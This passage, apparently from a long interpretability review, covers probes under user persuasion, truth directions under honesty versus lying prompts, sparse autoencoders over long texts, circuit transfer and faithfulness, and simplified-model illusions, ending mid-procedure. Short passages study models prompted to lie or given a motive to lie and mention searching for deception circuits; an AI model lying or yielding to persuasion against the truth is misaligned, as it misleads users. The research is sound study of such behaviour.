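*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) links the scores to answers the model has already given. Tran trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect first answers to trivia questions, then froze it. When a user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.848 to 0.649. When the user only asked again and the model kept its wrong answer, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer. Tran concludes that the probe on this model tracks the answer the model keeps. Results on Llama-3-8B gave some support, but the pattern did not hold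 on new questions for four other models.

Qwen still had information about which answers were correct after the user's persuasion. When Tran asked it whether its own answer was true, the probability it gave to "true" distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well after the persuasion (AUROC 0.862) as before (0.852). The drop in the probe's score therefore does not show that Qwen had lost this information.

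Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found something similar inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the direction from false to true statements under two prompts, one asking for honesty and one for lies. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, began to diverge around layer 9 of 32, and were almost opposite in later layers. True and false statements remained separable under both prompts. So the model seems to first represent the truth in the usual way, then transform it into the answer the prompt requires. The directions also rotated apart when the prompt didn't ask for lies but gave the model a role with a motive to lie, such as a salesperson on commission. The same rotation occurred when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to lying.

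Lampinen and colleagues found no such early stage in Gemma. The scores were already reversed in the first layers where factuality could be read reliably. Yang and colleagues did not study Gemma, so their account may not apply to it.

On balance, the role-play interpretation explains most of the conversation results, but it leaves open whether Gemma also kept the facts somewhere else. Training a new probe on chakra questions after the conversation would not settle this. The role's answer to those questions is usually the opposite of the true one, so any direction that tracks the role's answers also tracks the true answers, with its sign flipped. To separate the two, the probe would have to be trained on some conversations where the role asserts the truth and others where the role denies it, then tested on whole conversations left out of training.

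Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. They used few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions, and they studied only a few concepts. They read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not test whether the model uses the probed representations to choose its answer. The steering experiment doesn't settle this either, because it concerned a different position in the text. Asking a test question may also change the role the model is playing.

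### Sparse autoencoders and the order of a text

A label on a sparse autoencoder's latent carries the same risk, because people assume that it applies from the first token to the last. Lampinen and colleagues raise this concern without testing an SAE. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examine a related assumption in the training loss. For a text with T tokens, the loss is a sum of separate terms:

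L = Σ (‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ‖zₜ‖₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Shuffling the tokens' activations would leave this loss unchanged. Lubana and colleagues express the same point in terms of probability. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable latents under the prior assumption that

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where every factor is the same function. The loss therefore treats latents at different tokens as independent and expects about as many active latents late in a text as early on.

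Neither assumption matches language models' activations. In two models, the number of dimensions the activations occupy grew steadily with position in the text. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Lubana and colleagues also prove that an accurate SAE must sometimes give almost identical activations different sets of latents if activations vary in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents. A latent could then switch off late in a long conversation even though the model still represents the latent's concept.

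Their remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts the first part from earlier activations, and an ordinary sparse encoder describes the second, which is the new information. The sparsity penalty applies only to the second part.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. The predictable part grouped a story's tokens by event, whereas SAE latents grouped them mainly by word. In chats, it cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, which the SAEs did not. The researchers also had the model infer a network of links between words from a long sequence. Replacing the predictable part changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words, while replacing the other codes did not produce the expected changes.

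This evidence shows that SAEs miss slow-changing context, but it does not show that their latents change meaning during a text. Even if an SAE's independence assumption is wrong, one of its latents could detect complaints equally well at the start and end of a text. The remedy also makes labelling harder. Its predictable part is not sparse, and the researchers showed readable labels only for the part that behaves like an ordinary SAE.

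### Running the check

To test a probe or latent over a conversation, a researcher can ask the same questions at several points.

1. Write two balanced sets of yes/no questions, one on the conversation's topic and one on unrelated facts. Check that the model answers both sets well with no earlier conversation. Qwen3 14B got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right, so Lampinen and colleagues had no baseline from which to measure a change.

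2. Pause before the first message and after each exchange. At each point, add one question and one answer to a copy of the conversation, record the score, and discard the copy, so that earlier test questions can't affect later ones.

3. Keep the probe frozen. Report the margin for each set, the share of questions that have reversed, and the average score, which reveals shifts that the margin misses. For a latent, use its activation value as the score.

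4. Record the model's own answer at each point. If it changes together with the score, the probe may be following the answer. Questions on which the answer and the truth disagree are the most informative. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, a 2026 paper on this problem, points out that a probe for truth and a probe for the model's own judgement should rank such cases in opposite orders.

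5. Run control conversations: an unrelated one of the same length, the same claims presented as a story, and one in which the model changes sides. The unrelated one matters because *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context can move truth scores considerably.

6. If the scores reverse, train one probe on several points and several conversations, and test it on a conversation it has not seen. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) pooled turns in this way to find a direction for agreement, after separate directions for each turn proved most similar between neighbouring turns. Refitting at every turn can create an apparent reversal. On one of Jayabahu's prompts, a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 with rivals and a frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect with allies.

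## Does a circuit explain variants of its task?

Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts built from a few templates. A variant is the same task with different wording, more items to track, or different kinds of names. To test whether a circuit explains a variant, a researcher keeps the circuit fixed, ablates the rest of the model, and compares the circuit's score on the variant with the full model's.

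Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 2 on the variant and the fully ablated model has 0. The test can come out in three ways:

- The circuit scores 1.9. It still matches the model, with a faithfulness of 0.95.
- The circuit scores 4. It does the task, but with a faithfulness of 2 it no longer matches the model, which prefers the right answer much less strongly.
- The circuit scores 0.2, so its faithfulness is 0.1. It fails on the variant.

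Someone who only counted right answers would take a score of 4 for a success.

### A circuit that did better than its model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They wrote prompts on which the circuit's three-step procedure should fail, because discarding every repeated name leaves no answer. They inserted "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. In a longer version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times.

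| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's score divided by the model's, as in the original study. The model's score fell on the new prompts, while the circuit's barely did. The model's logit difference of 2.118 still corresponds to odds of about 89 to 11 in favor of Mary.

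The cause was the ablation. In the original prompts John is the only repeated name, so the circuit's connections to the heads that detect repetition start from the second "John". Connections from other words to those heads had little effect there, and the circuit leaves them out. On the new prompts, this has the following consequences:

1. The researcher keeps the connections from the second "John" and replaces what the other words would have sent with averages.
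2. The heads that detect repetition therefore receive no information about the second "Mary". The only repetition they can signal is John's.
3. The S-Inhibition heads pick up this signal and attend to the second "John".
4. The Name Mover heads then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary".

The attention patterns fit this account. One S-Inhibition head attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the circuit. Two other S-Inhibition heads attended mostly to "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why GPT-2 small still tends to answer correctly.

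So the circuit's definition contained the answer. It refers to the second mention of the person who gives the drink, which someone has to mark in every prompt, and that person is always the wrong answer. Keeping the repetition of his name and deleting the repetition of Mary's in effect marks his name as the one to reject. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the usual label for the marked word. It cannot happen on the original prompts because they repeat only one name.

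They then searched for circuits on the new prompts using Wang and colleagues' method. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. The circuit for prompts with two mentions of Mary had 10 more connections, which carry information from the second "Mary", and the circuit for three mentions had 20 more. The original connections therefore make up 92% and 85% of the connections in the new circuits.

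The added connections made the circuits worse at the task because the S-Inhibition heads could now suppress Mary as well as John. Logit differences fell to 1.621 and 0.974, which brought faithfulness to just under 0.8 for both variants. A researcher who chose circuits by their task score would have rejected these connections, even though they made the explanation more accurate.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The model does reuse the circuit's heads on the variants, but the three-step procedure doesn't generalise, because it gives no answer where the model usually gives the correct one. The model also did better when Mary was the first name in the sentence, which the procedure can't explain because it doesn't refer to order. The researchers traced this effect to a Previous Token head that attends mainly to whichever name comes first. They left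 a full account of how the model chooses between two repeated names to later work.

The difference between doing a task and matching the model also matters for the claim that one task has many circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* supports its proof with a search in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for the indirect object task, the researchers searched again with a penalty on the connections in that circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both were 100% accurate.

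*All Circuits Lead to Rome* measures a circuit's accuracy by setting everything outside the circuit to zero and counting how often the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. A circuit could therefore score 100% with a third of the full model's logit difference, or three times as much. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, so each contains connections that matter. The experiment is good evidence that very different sets of connections can do the task, but weaker evidence that both reproduce what the model does.

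### Testing circuits on each other's variants

In a larger study, *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits with the model's own logit differences. They built 32 variants of four tasks and tested them on GPT-2 small and two mid-sized models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one of the boxes contains. Each circuit kept the 5% of connections with the highest scores.

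For two variants A and B, they compared the circuit from A with the one found on B itself:

shortfall = f(C_B, B) − f(C_A, B)

Here f(C, B) is the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts from B. Transfer from A to B fails if the shortfall exceeds a margin for noise. Each variant's margin comes from resampling its 200 test prompts twice, recording the difference between the circuit's two scores, and repeating this 2,000 times. The margin is the difference that only 5% of the repeats exceeded. The transfer test uses the larger of the two variants' margins.

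| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Most pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mainly describe that task. Two of its variants are about the first and the eighth of eight boxes. In Qwen, the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, so it misses most of what the model does on those prompts. The circuit for the eighth box scored 0.93 on them. The paper's main text also gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.

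In the other direction, the circuit for the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, where the native circuit scored 0.80. Rai and colleagues count this as successful transfer because their rule only excludes circuits that score too low. The Qwen circuit for lists of eight boxes also counts as a success, although it scored 1.98 on lists of two, which means it produces about twice the model's effect. Some of the successes are therefore circuits that do the task without matching the model, like the one that Nainani and colleagues studied.

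The rule can also wrongly count a transfer as a failure. In Qwen, the native circuit for questions about the third box scored 1.08, and the eighth-box circuit scored 0.96 on the same questions. The transfer counts as a failure even though 0.96 is closer to 1. This pair is one of the seven that transfer in neither direction. In another of the seven, one shortfall exceeded the margin by less than a percentage point.

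The most convincing failures involve the indirect object task, with ordinary names in one variant and labels such as "Person X" in the other. In all three models, neither variant's circuit transferred to the other variant. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for labels. On names, the circuit for labels scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit for names.

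Even here, the margin covers only noise in the test prompts, not noise in circuit discovery, which can be considerable. When the researchers found circuits on separate halves of one variant's data, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58. A shortfall slightly larger than the margin could therefore come from an unlucky sample of the data used to find the circuits.

One of the variants has the same form as Nainani and colleagues' prompts that repeat both names. On this variant, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found on the original prompts in GPT-2 small scored 0.61 and the native circuit scored 0.56, so there was no sign of S2 Hacking. This is probably because Rai and colleagues' circuits don't select connections from particular words, and their replacement values come from a prompt that still repeats Mary. Whether a circuit outperforms the model on a variant can therefore depend on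 how researchers define and ablate the circuit.

### One circuit from two mechanisms

If circuits don't transfer between variants of a task, pooling the variants can yield a single circuit that scores well on all of them, but the high score doesn't show that the model has a single mechanism. Discovery methods typically score each connection on every example and average the scores, so the pooled circuit may be a union of separate circuits for different variants.

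Suppose one connection has an importance of 0.8 on addition and 0 on entity binding, another has the reverse, and a third has 0.1 on both. In an equal mixture of the two tasks, their average importances are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. A circuit limited to two connections will contain the two specialised ones. It will do well on both tasks, because it includes whichever connection an example needs.

Rai and colleagues found this pattern when they deliberately mixed whole tasks. In Llama, the scores were:

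| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. The other 2% were in neither. No one could tell from the mixed circuit's scores that it combines two circuits that are nearly useless on each other's task.

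The mixture need not be equal. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found using only sequence completion data had a faithfulness of −0.47 on the indirect object task. Once indirect object prompts made up 30% of the data, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit made for that task. But mixed data does not always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. With a cruder method of scoring connections, the mixed Llama circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

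To avoid blending mechanisms, Rai and colleagues add a grouping step before discovery:

1. Score every connection on each example separately.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each list of marks to 20 numbers, and let a clustering algorithm put examples with similar numbers in the same group.
4. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.
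5. Score every group's circuit on held-out examples of all kinds.

The algorithm does not see the task labels, but when the data mixed different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. The researchers also ran it on the seven pairs of variants that had transferred in neither direction. It placed all of the indirect object examples and 87% to 99% of the entity binding examples in groups made up mostly of their own variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

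The results for the groups' circuits were less clear. In four of the seven cases, different circuits explained different variants, but random groups produced a similar boundary in two. For pairs that had transferred in at least one direction, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers had to set the number of groups to the number of variants because the automatic criterion split these datasets too finely. The method also assumes that examples with different important connections involve different computations. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which seems the right level of confidence.

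### Different connections, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that assumption directly with their 75 circuits for copying sequences. In each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control. At first sight, the circuits look specialised. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the rarest band kept 3.2% of the model's connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones.

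To see whether the differences had a function, the researchers started from the connections that all five conditions share. They added the connections found only in one band's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Their measure is

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other bands) / (gain on the circuit's own band)

An efficiency of 1 means the supposedly specialised connections help equally in every band, and an efficiency near 0 means they help only in their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, so the efficiency was 0.97. The other models ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Adding the same number of random connections produced a gain of at most 0.03.

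When the researchers repeated the extraction, only 1% to 2% of the specialised connections appeared in all three runs for their band. The lopsided transfer between rare and common words seems to follow from circuit size, since a larger circuit is more likely to contain the connections a smaller one uses. In a repeat of the study on subject–verb agreement, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and transfer was lopsided in the opposite direction in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency was again high, at 0.94 or above.

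The interchange interventions add limited support for this. In the four larger models, swapping an internal state between bands changed the answer as predicted at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. However, the swaps worked best at fairly late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. They show that the bands share a format for the answer, but the bands could in principle use different steps to produce it.

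### Scoring only the connections in the circuit

These transfer results come from edge-level scoring. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B but not the one from A to head C. Edge-level scoring sends A's real output to B and a replacement value to C. Source-level scoring sends the real output to both, because A is the source of at least one selected connection. C can then use A's output to contribute to the answer, even though the circuit leaves out the connection between them.

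In Pythia-1.4B, the connections shared by all five conditions were about 12% accurate with edge-level scoring and about 97% accurate with source-level scoring. With source-level scoring, almost any of these circuits would have passed a transfer test on almost any band, whether or not the bands share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level scores as the main measure and treat source-level scores as an upper bound.

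Edge-level scoring does not protect against S2 Hacking, which arose from selecting connections from a particular word. Defining the circuit precisely stops information from leaking through unselected connections, but it can also remove information that the full model would have had to handle. Comparing the circuit's score with the full model's helps to detect this removal.

### Could the test have missed a real difference?

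Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a positive control with six small transformers that copied after one cue and answered from memory after another. Transfer efficiency between these two routes was −0.06, far below the 0.81 to 0.97 between frequency bands. Circuits for different routes had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same route.

The control shows that the procedure detects a large, clean separation in tiny models, but not that it can detect subtler differences in pretrained models. The main test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 on a circuit's own band, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones.

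The researchers found advantages of 0.016 to 0.029, which were statistically significant in all five models. They attribute these advantages to the replacement values, because the advantage nearly disappeared when they used zeros instead. But zeros damaged the larger models so badly that almost no gain was left to compare. With averages as replacements, the advantage in the three largest models was 0.05 to 0.07, although it was not statistically significant. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible. Each circuit also includes or excludes a connection at every word position at once, so the circuits could not show whether two bands used the same connection at different positions.

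### Same heads, different signals

The opposite mistake is to infer the same computation from the same components. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for each prompt separately and record what the heads receive as well as which heads take part. Before normalisation, a head's attention from one word to another is

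score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the vectors at the two positions and Ω is a fixed matrix for that head. Each vector is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the score splits into contributions, each from one component along one direction. The method removes the largest contributions until the head's attention falls below a threshold. It calls the removed contributions signals, and then traces the components that sent them in the same way.

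On the indirect object task, the resulting circuits fell into clusters that depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. The same heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. When the researchers translated the task, the model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language.

Franco and colleagues interpret this as distinct mechanisms for identifying the right name. Different signals aren't enough to show that, because two signals can carry the same information in different forms. Rai and colleagues' results for name order in GPT-2 small partly support the interpretation. On prompts where the giver's name comes first, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.85, while the circuit found on prompts with the other order scored 0.52. On prompts with the other order, the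 circuit found on them scored 0.59 and the giver-first circuit scored 0.55. So name order affects which connections the explanation needs, but the giver-first circuit covers both orders about as well as a separate circuit for each.

### Reconciling the results

Rai and colleagues found frequent failures of transfer and Bayat Makou and colleagues found almost none, but they changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied word frequency, which leaves the structure of the prompt alone. Rai and colleagues made changes such as adding an eighth box or a third person, which alter what the model has to keep track of. The results agree where the tasks are similar. Rai and colleagues' sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

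The studies also use different scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, which is less strict than faithfulness based on logit differences. If a circuit's logit difference falls from 3 to 1, it has lost two thirds of the effect but can still give the right answer every time.

| Finding | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Two circuits have different connections | Discovery made different choices | Sampling noise, or several routes for one computation |
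| Both circuits match the model on both variants | They are interchangeable for the behaviour measured | Each circuit may combine two mechanisms |
| Only one circuit matches the model on both | The other lacks something that one variant needs | One mechanism, which the better circuit captures more fully |
| Neither matches the model on the other's variant | Each lacks something that the other variant needs | One algorithm in different components, or noise in discovery |
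| A circuit does the task better than the model | The ablation removed something that matters on the variant | The circuit's components may still do their usual jobs |

One-way transfer is the easiest of these to overinterpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results raise a more mundane possibility, that the circuits differ in size. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same number of connections, which rules this out, but that number may be enough for an easy variant and too few for a hard one.

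Failure in both directions is stronger evidence of different mechanisms, and the pairs with names and labels are the best examples so far. The evidence is weaker for the agreement task, where Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between two groups of templates. They describe one case in which they tried to push the model towards plural verbs on one sentence using a circuit from another, but pushed it towards singular verbs instead. A single reversal shows that the problem can occur, but not that the two groups of templates generally need different circuits.

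Wu and colleagues also tested whether models with very few non-zero weights would have to use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased to a comparable extent. The sparser models may therefore just use each component for more purposes.

### A decision procedure

Someone with a circuit and a new variant can proceed as follows.

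1. Score the full model and the fully ablated model on the variant. If they are close, stop, because faithfulness will be unstable. Rai and colleagues dropped one pair of variants for this reason after its noise margin reached about 122 percentage points.

2. Score the frozen circuit with edge-level scoring. Report its logit difference next to the model's, as well as the ratio, and repeat the test with another kind of replacement value.

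3. If faithfulness is close to 1, the circuit matches the model on average. Individual prompts may still go wrong, so the next checks are whether the circuit predicts the model's errors and how badly it does on its worst inputs.

4. If faithfulness is well above 1, look for what the ablation removed. Restore the connections from one group of words at a time, starting with words that the variant added. If the circuit's score falls to the model's, the circuit was incomplete, and the restored connections show what was missing.

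5. If faithfulness is well below 1, find circuits on both variants several times and keep the connections that most runs select. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Then score each circuit on both variants, and judge it by its distance from 1 in either direction.

6. If transfer works only one way, repeat the comparison with larger circuits. A failure that disappears when the weaker circuit gets more connections suggests that this circuit was too small.

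7. If transfer fails both ways at every size, test the algorithm itself. For the indirect object task, this could mean copying the signal for "the first person is repeated" from a prompt with names into one with labels. If the model then rejects the first label, the variants share that step even though their circuits differ. If nothing changes, the signal may have a different form in the two variants, so the researcher should check that the same swap works within each variant before concluding that the step is different.

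8. If the original circuit came from pooled variants, report its score on each one separately. Then group the examples by their important connections, find a circuit for each group, and do the same with random groups. Separate mechanisms are a reasonable hypothesis only if the real groups' circuits divide the examples more clearly than the random groups' circuits do.

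## Does an explanation predict behaviour on new inputs?

A circuit can match a model's average score on new prompts and still fail to match its behaviour on many of them. A stricter test is to use the explanation to predict what the model will do on each shifted input, and to write the prediction down before running the model. Otherwise, anyone who has seen the outputs can adjust the explanation until it fits them.

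The predictions should also be compared with a baseline. If a model answers 90% of the shifted prompts correctly, someone who knows nothing about its internals can match its answers on 90% of them by always predicting the correct answer. To beat that baseline, an explanation has to predict some of the model's errors. Peng and colleagues recommend testing the predictions on controlled shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism and break competing shortcuts.

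### Matching brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their main task uses Dyck languages, which consist of sequences of correctly matched brackets. After "([{}]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")", because "(" is the only bracket still open.

The nesting depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In "([{}]" the depths are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. To find the bracket that needs closing, a model can look for the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. Here the current depth is 1, and the only opening bracket at depth 1 is "(".

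The researchers trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on 200,000 sequences, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. They then tested the models on three kinds of new sequence:

- Familiar structures. The pattern of opening and closing brackets appeared in training, but with other bracket types. "([])" and "{()}" share a structure.
- New structures. The pattern did not appear in training, but the depth stays within the limit.
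- Greater depth. The brackets are nested up to 20 deep.

The models were perfectly accurate on familiar structures, almost perfectly accurate on new ones, and about 75% accurate at greater depth. They seemed to use the method just described, with the first layer computing the depth and the second layer finding the matching bracket.

### Three simplified models

An attention head computes two vectors at each position, a query and a key. The attention that position i gives to position j grows with the dot product of i's query and j's key. Researchers often interpret a head by looking at simplified versions of these vectors. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications of the second layer's head:

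- Projection. They collected queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences, found the few directions that account for most of their size, and removed everything else from each vector.
- Clustering. They grouped the queries and keys from the same sequences, and replaced each new vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention. They left the vectors alone but gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

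In each case, they left the rest of the model unchanged and ran the result as a replacement model. The replacement's output on a new sequence is the explanation's prediction of what the original model will do.

The replacement that used projection onto only four of the 32 dimensions made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On new structures it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Clustering gave similar results. Someone who relied on either simplification would therefore have underestimated how well the model generalises.

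The version with one-hot attention matched the original model on familiar and new structures, but did slightly better at greater depth. The original sometimes gave the most attention to the right bracket and still made the wrong prediction, because it also attended to other brackets. For example, if the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and three brackets of another type get 20% each, the original may follow the combined 60% and choose the wrong type, while the one-hot version uses only the right bracket. For safety, a simplified version that does better than the original is more worrying than one that does worse, because it leads people to expect success where the model fails.

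### What the discarded directions carried

The largest directions encoded depth only coarsely. One of them mainly separated odd depths from even ones. Parity helps because matching brackets always have the same parity, but it isn't enough for more complicated structures. After "([]", the only opening bracket at an odd depth is "(", so parity alone identifies the match. After "([{}]", both "(" and "{" are at odd depths, so the model needs the exact depth to choose between them.

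The errors fit this account. On new structures, the simplified models usually attended to a position an even number of steps from the right one, so they had kept the parity but lost some of the detail about depth. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the original model may represent greater depths partly along other directions, which the projection drops because it was fitted to shallow sequences.

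Fitting the projection or the clusters to more varied data might therefore help, but it would not solve the whole problem, because a direction can matter for the answer and still account for little of the vectors' size. One-hot attention also failed at greater depth, although it doesn't depend on any data. The result differs in this respect from the BERT illusion, where a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the choice of text, and from a dictionary that no longer fits the activations.

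### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on four-layer models that predict the next character of a program. They trained them on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

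Agreement was consistently lower in the new languages than in Java, but deeper nesting made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that in real code, unlike in Dyck languages, other parts of the context also help predict the bracket type.

The gap was small for spaces and keywords, which depend mostly on nearby text, and largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the new languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help copy what followed it. This apparently takes more of the head's dimensions in an unfamiliar language.

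In another task, models turned instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The simplifications worked as well on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar ones, but slightly worse on longer sequences. All these models are small, and the researchers simplified only single heads. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger discrepancies.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the same concern about sparse autoencoders and other networks that researchers study in place of a model's own activations. Such a substitute may contain features and circuits that the model lacks. It may also miss some that the model has, so failing to find a deception circuit in the substitute doesn't prove that the model has none. The bracket experiments show that a substitute could miss features or circuits by dropping a direction that matters only on unfamiliar inputs.

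### Predicting which rule a model will follow

An explanation may be too crude to predict single outputs and still predict a model's general behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a sequence of round brackets is acceptable. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly:

- Counting: accept the sequence if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
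- Nesting: accept it only if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point.

The counting rule accepts "())(" because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the nesting rule rejects it because they are not properly nested. Sequences like this appeared only in the test data. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar sequences, but some followed the counting rule on the new ones and others came close to the nesting rule. Another 18 models, each with a single layer, accepted any new sequence that began with an opening bracket, although they didn't do this on familiar data.

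Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow by looking only at its attention on familiar sequences. In some models, an attention head reliably distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. They predicted that models with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested sequences. About a third of the models that rejected most of these sequences had no such head.

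On models held out from the analysis, a simple baseline predicted the rule better than the attention pattern did. The baseline used the number of layers and the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention pattern. But when the held-out models had a combination of these settings that was missing from the other data, the baseline was barely better than chance (0.54), while the attention pattern still had an AUROC of 0.73.

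Many of the heads that predicted the nesting rule made models less likely to follow it. Li and colleagues ablated attention by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of these heads then followed the rule less, as expected, but models with another type followed it more. A component can therefore be a good predictor of a model's behaviour without causing that behaviour.

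Ablation on familiar data would not have revealed these roles. It lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the effects of ablation on familiar and new data were only weakly correlated (0.24). The researchers suggest that backup components may compensate on familiar sequences but fail on new ones.

They found a similar predictive pattern in 79 models that turn English statements into questions, with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating the heads in these models made almost no difference in either direction. In both tasks, they could check the link between heads and rules across many models whose behaviour on new data they could measure. Someone studying a single large model has no comparable set of models to learn from.

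### Predicting whether an answer is right

The most favourable evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. After the model answered, they used an explanation to predict whether the answer was correct. This is easier than predicting the answer itself, but it is useful when nobody has checked the answer.

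Their method starts with a high-level causal model, which is a short list of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. One of their tasks asks whether an item costs between two given prices. Its causal model has two intermediate variables:

P = (the item costs more than the lower price)

Q = (the item costs less than the upper price)

The answer is "yes" if both are true.

The next step is to locate each variable in the language model. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions by interchange intervention. If the columns of R are these directions, all perpendicular and of length one, then the intervention is

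h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The swap replaces the part of h_base that lies along the learned directions with the corresponding part of h_source, and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the base prompt asks whether a $5 item costs between $2 and $8, and the source prompt asks the same about a $3 item and a range of $6 to $8. P is false in the source. If the directions encode P, copying the source's values along them into the base run should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Training adjusts R to maximise the number of swaps that give the predicted answer. It uses only examples that the model answers correctly, so the result describes how the model produces correct answers.

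### Counterfactual simulation, step by step

For the indirect object task, the key variable is the position of the name to output, either "first" or "second". Suppose a researcher has located this variable using English names and wants to know whether to trust the model on Chinese names.

1. Run the model on the new prompt. Li Bai and Du Fu are working at a shop, and Du Fu gives a book to someone. The model answers "Li Bai", so the position should be "first".
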